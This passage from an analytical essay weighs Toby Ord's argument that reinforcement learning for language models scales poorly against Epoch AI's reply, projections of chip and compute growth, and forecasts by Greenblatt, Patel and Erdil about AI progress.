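Each step of Xiaomi's run used about 3 billion tokens and produced about 25,000 scores, containing at most 25,000 bits of information. Pre-training on the same number of tokens would supply about 9 billion bits, or 360,000 times as many.

Richer grading can narrow the gap. A grader that runs 20 tests and reports how many passed can give 21 different scores, so each score carries up to log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits. Ord accepts that partial credit helps but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from each score. Distillation, which Xiaomi used after RL, gives the model a target at every token, but it needs a teacher that is already good at the task.

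Some bits are also more valuable than others, as Ord acknowledges. Much of what a model learns in pre-training is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas it is nearly always useful to know whether a repair worked. A small amount of information can also have a large effect if the model already has the necessary skills and only needs to learn when to use them, as in the experiment where changing 4% of a model's tokens produced most of the gain from RL.

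The number of bits doesn't by itself explain the shallow slope. If RL were 360,000 times less efficient at every stage, its curve on a logarithmic chart would move to the right but keep the same slope. The slope falls only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on, which can happen when attempts get longer. Suppose their length grows in proportion to the number of updates. Ten times as many updates then take about 100 times as much compute, because the attempts are also about ten times as long. A score that rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in updates would rise half as steeply when plotted against compute. Developers can partly avoid this by keeping attempts short, as Xiaomi's team did by grading the quality of successful solutions.

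Ord suspects that the shortage of information limits the breadth of what RL teaches more than its depth. DeepMind's early agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. If language models behave the same way, more compute will keep improving them at whatever companies train them to do but will help little elsewhere, which would be a problem for the fourth premise as well as the fifth.

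### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of this. For tasks that a model can already solve with enough thinking, longer thinking often seems to use compute more efficiently than more RL. But RL also makes new tasks possible. If a model's score stops rising at 40% however long it thinks, Ord's exchange rate between the two kinds of compute no longer applies above that score.

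Epoch AI objects to the 10,000-fold figure mainly because the data are thin. OpenAI's o1 charts have only a few points, and OpenAI removed the numbers from their compute axis. The slope also depends on the training method. In a study that Epoch AI cites, one recipe had more than twice the slope of the group-relative method on similar tests, though with much less compute than o1 or o3 used. If OpenAI doubled its slope in the same way, Ord's 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold, the same as for longer thinking.

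Such gains are plausible because OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute carefully while it was a small part of the total. Epoch AI expects that much of the improvement came from better and more varied tasks. If so, the slope depends on the third premise, because a company that ran short of good tasks would gain less from each tenfold increase in compute.

Epoch AI also argues that the cost of longer thinking falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million to match that score in December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would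 cost $500 two years later.

Other researchers have measured this trend and got very different answers:

| Study | What it measured | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given benchmark score | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought* | Cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks | 13 times cheaper |
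| Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence* | Posted prices, adjusted for model quality | about 2 times cheaper |
| The same study by Zhu | Price of each completed task | no longer falling |

The first two studies track the price of a fixed level of ability, so they apply to a customer who waits for last year's results to become cheap. Zhu's last measure is closer to the experience of customers who move to newer reasoning models, because those models' higher token use cancels out their lower price per token. That supports the fourth step of Ord's argument. Zhu's estimates depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those that may have leaked into training data barely changes the ranking of models, but it shifts the quality-adjusted rate by 0.49 log points a year, against a main estimate of 0.73.

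Running agents more efficiently also lowers the cost of RL, since the agent has to generate its practice attempts. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work. Generating attempts took 43.8% of the larger MiMo model's RL budget, so the same improvement would cut the cost of a similar run by about a fifth, which is useful but small compared with a tenfold increase in the size of the run.

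### Ord's forecast a year later

AI progress did not visibly slow in the year after Ord's essay. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. That score was above the trend reasoning models had followed before GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

Continued progress is evidence against the view that AI would stall when cheap RL ran out, but it doesn't refute Ord's forecast, which was about cost. Companies may have paid the higher price. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Better pre-training, better methods and longer thinking also contributed to the new models, and the companies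 have not published how much of the gains came from RL. To test the forecast properly, outsiders would need to know how much RL compute successive models used and how each one scored with the same amount of thinking.

Xiaomi's figures show that at least one developer could still scale up RL tenfold in 2026 with a relatively small increase in total compute. If its main RL run lasted 30 steps, it used about 90 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the 30 trillion used in pre-training. Even if each RL token took ten times as much compute as a pre-training token, the run would have used only 3% as much compute as pre-training. A tenfold increase in RL would then raise total compute from 1.03 to 1.3 times the pre-training amount, an increase of about 26%. A second tenfold increase would raise it to 4 times the pre-training amount, roughly tripling the total.

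### How soon the next tenfold increase could come

For companies that have used up this cheap range, the pace depends largely on how fast the world makes AI chips. In October 2026 You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If compute for RL grows at the same rate, a tenfold increase takes:

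ln 10 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 2.5 years

At that pace, the millionfold increase in Ord's comparison with a GPT generation would take about 15 years, and the 50,000-fold version about 12.

These estimates assume that each company keeps the same share of the world's compute and spends the same share of it on RL, but both shares can change. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in 1.7 years. A company could increase its RL compute even faster by moving compute from other uses. If it raised RL's share from 10% to 40% while its total compute grew 2.5-fold, it would have ten times as much RL compute within a year.

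Both kinds of growth have limits. OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling it each year only if worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres more than doubled annually, from around $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

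Serving customers also takes chips that could be used for training. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, May 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A company that moves chips from serving customers to training gives up current revenue to develop a better model.

Longer tasks slow things down further, because each attempt then uses up more of the compute. Ord cites METR's finding that the time horizon of AI models doubled about every seven months. That is 3.3-fold a year, which is faster than the growth in chip sales. If developers lengthen their training tasks at that rate, the time needed to get ten times as many attempts depends on how quickly the number of tokens in each attempt grows:

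| Growth in tokens per attempt | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Compute grows 4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
| As the square root of task length (1.8-fold a year) | 7 years | 3 years |
| In proportion to task length (3.3-fold a year) | Never; attempts fall by about a quarter each year | 12 years |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because newer models often need fewer tokens for the same work, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath. An agent can also learn things from a long attempt that it can't learn from many short ones. Even so, a tenfold increase in compute may provide much less than ten times as much practice. Ord's curves already include the effect of any increase in attempt length while OpenAI trained o1 and o3, but they come from competition mathematics, where an attempt takes thousands of tokens rather than the million or more that a long agent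 task might need.

The fifth premise is therefore reasonable for the next tenfold increase in compute, which the largest companies could reach in about two years and smaller ones could often afford now. It is doubtful for several such increases in a row. Those would take most of a decade at the current rate of chip production, unless better methods reduced the compute each gain requires.

### Three forecasts

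The three forecasts below differ largely in how much they expect from better tasks, better methods and more compute.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Premise it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt, 2025 | Better environments will keep progress near its trend, not push it above | Third: the supply of suitable tasks |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030 | Fourth: gains reach work outside the sandbox |
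| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation will come around 2040, as a median estimate | Fifth: the next increases in compute are affordable |

Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, argued that better environments had probably driven much of the recent progress, so the existing trend already included them. This was a reply to people who expected a sudden leap once companies replaced their poor environments with good ones. A steady trend consists of many separate advances, each of which can look like a breakthrough to the people working on it. Without new advances, progress would fall below the trend. On this view, companies need a growing supply of good tasks just to maintain the present pace.

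Greenblatt's trend was still fast enough that, if it continued, AI would be able to complete half of all self-contained, easily checked month-long tasks within three years. Greenblatt also allowed for surprises, and counted perhaps two breakthroughs in about 20 years that had clearly broken the trend. Claude Fable 5.2's score suggests that progress in 2026 was somewhat faster than before, but it doesn't show whether better environments caused this.

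One route to faster progress is for AI to build its own environments. Greenblatt guessed that this would require models that could complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time, and that such models might exist by 2028. He expected the effect to build gradually as models gave human engineers more help.

Patel expects a much larger effect from AI that does AI research. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives a shorter timeline, with AI matching the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most. The main reason for the change was progress in mathematics, where models went from adding unreliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026.

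Patel argues that AI research suits these models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians value new concepts and theories, while an AI company mostly wants to know which changes improve training, and it can find out by running experiments. There is already some evidence that AI is speeding up this research. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI.

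Faster research would relax the fifth premise. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and better methods double what each unit of compute achieves, the two together grow fivefold a year, and a tenfold increase takes 1.4 years. If methods improved tenfold a year, it would take about nine months. But this depends on models being able to invent such methods, which they largely failed to do in Epoch AI's test. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) accepts that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity.

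Erdil, who helped write Mechanize's essay on the cost of tasks and now works at Google DeepMind, doubts that better methods can replace more resources for long. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil considers whether AI could keep speeding up its own development with fixed compute and roughly fixed real-world data. For that to produce about ten years of progress in six months, each improvement would have to make the next one easier over a very long range. Erdil puts the chance of this within three years at 10–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts it above 50%.

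If Erdil is right, progress will still depend on the supply of chips and data, and each tenfold increase will take years. Erdil still expects substantial gains, including AI that by the end of 2027 can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
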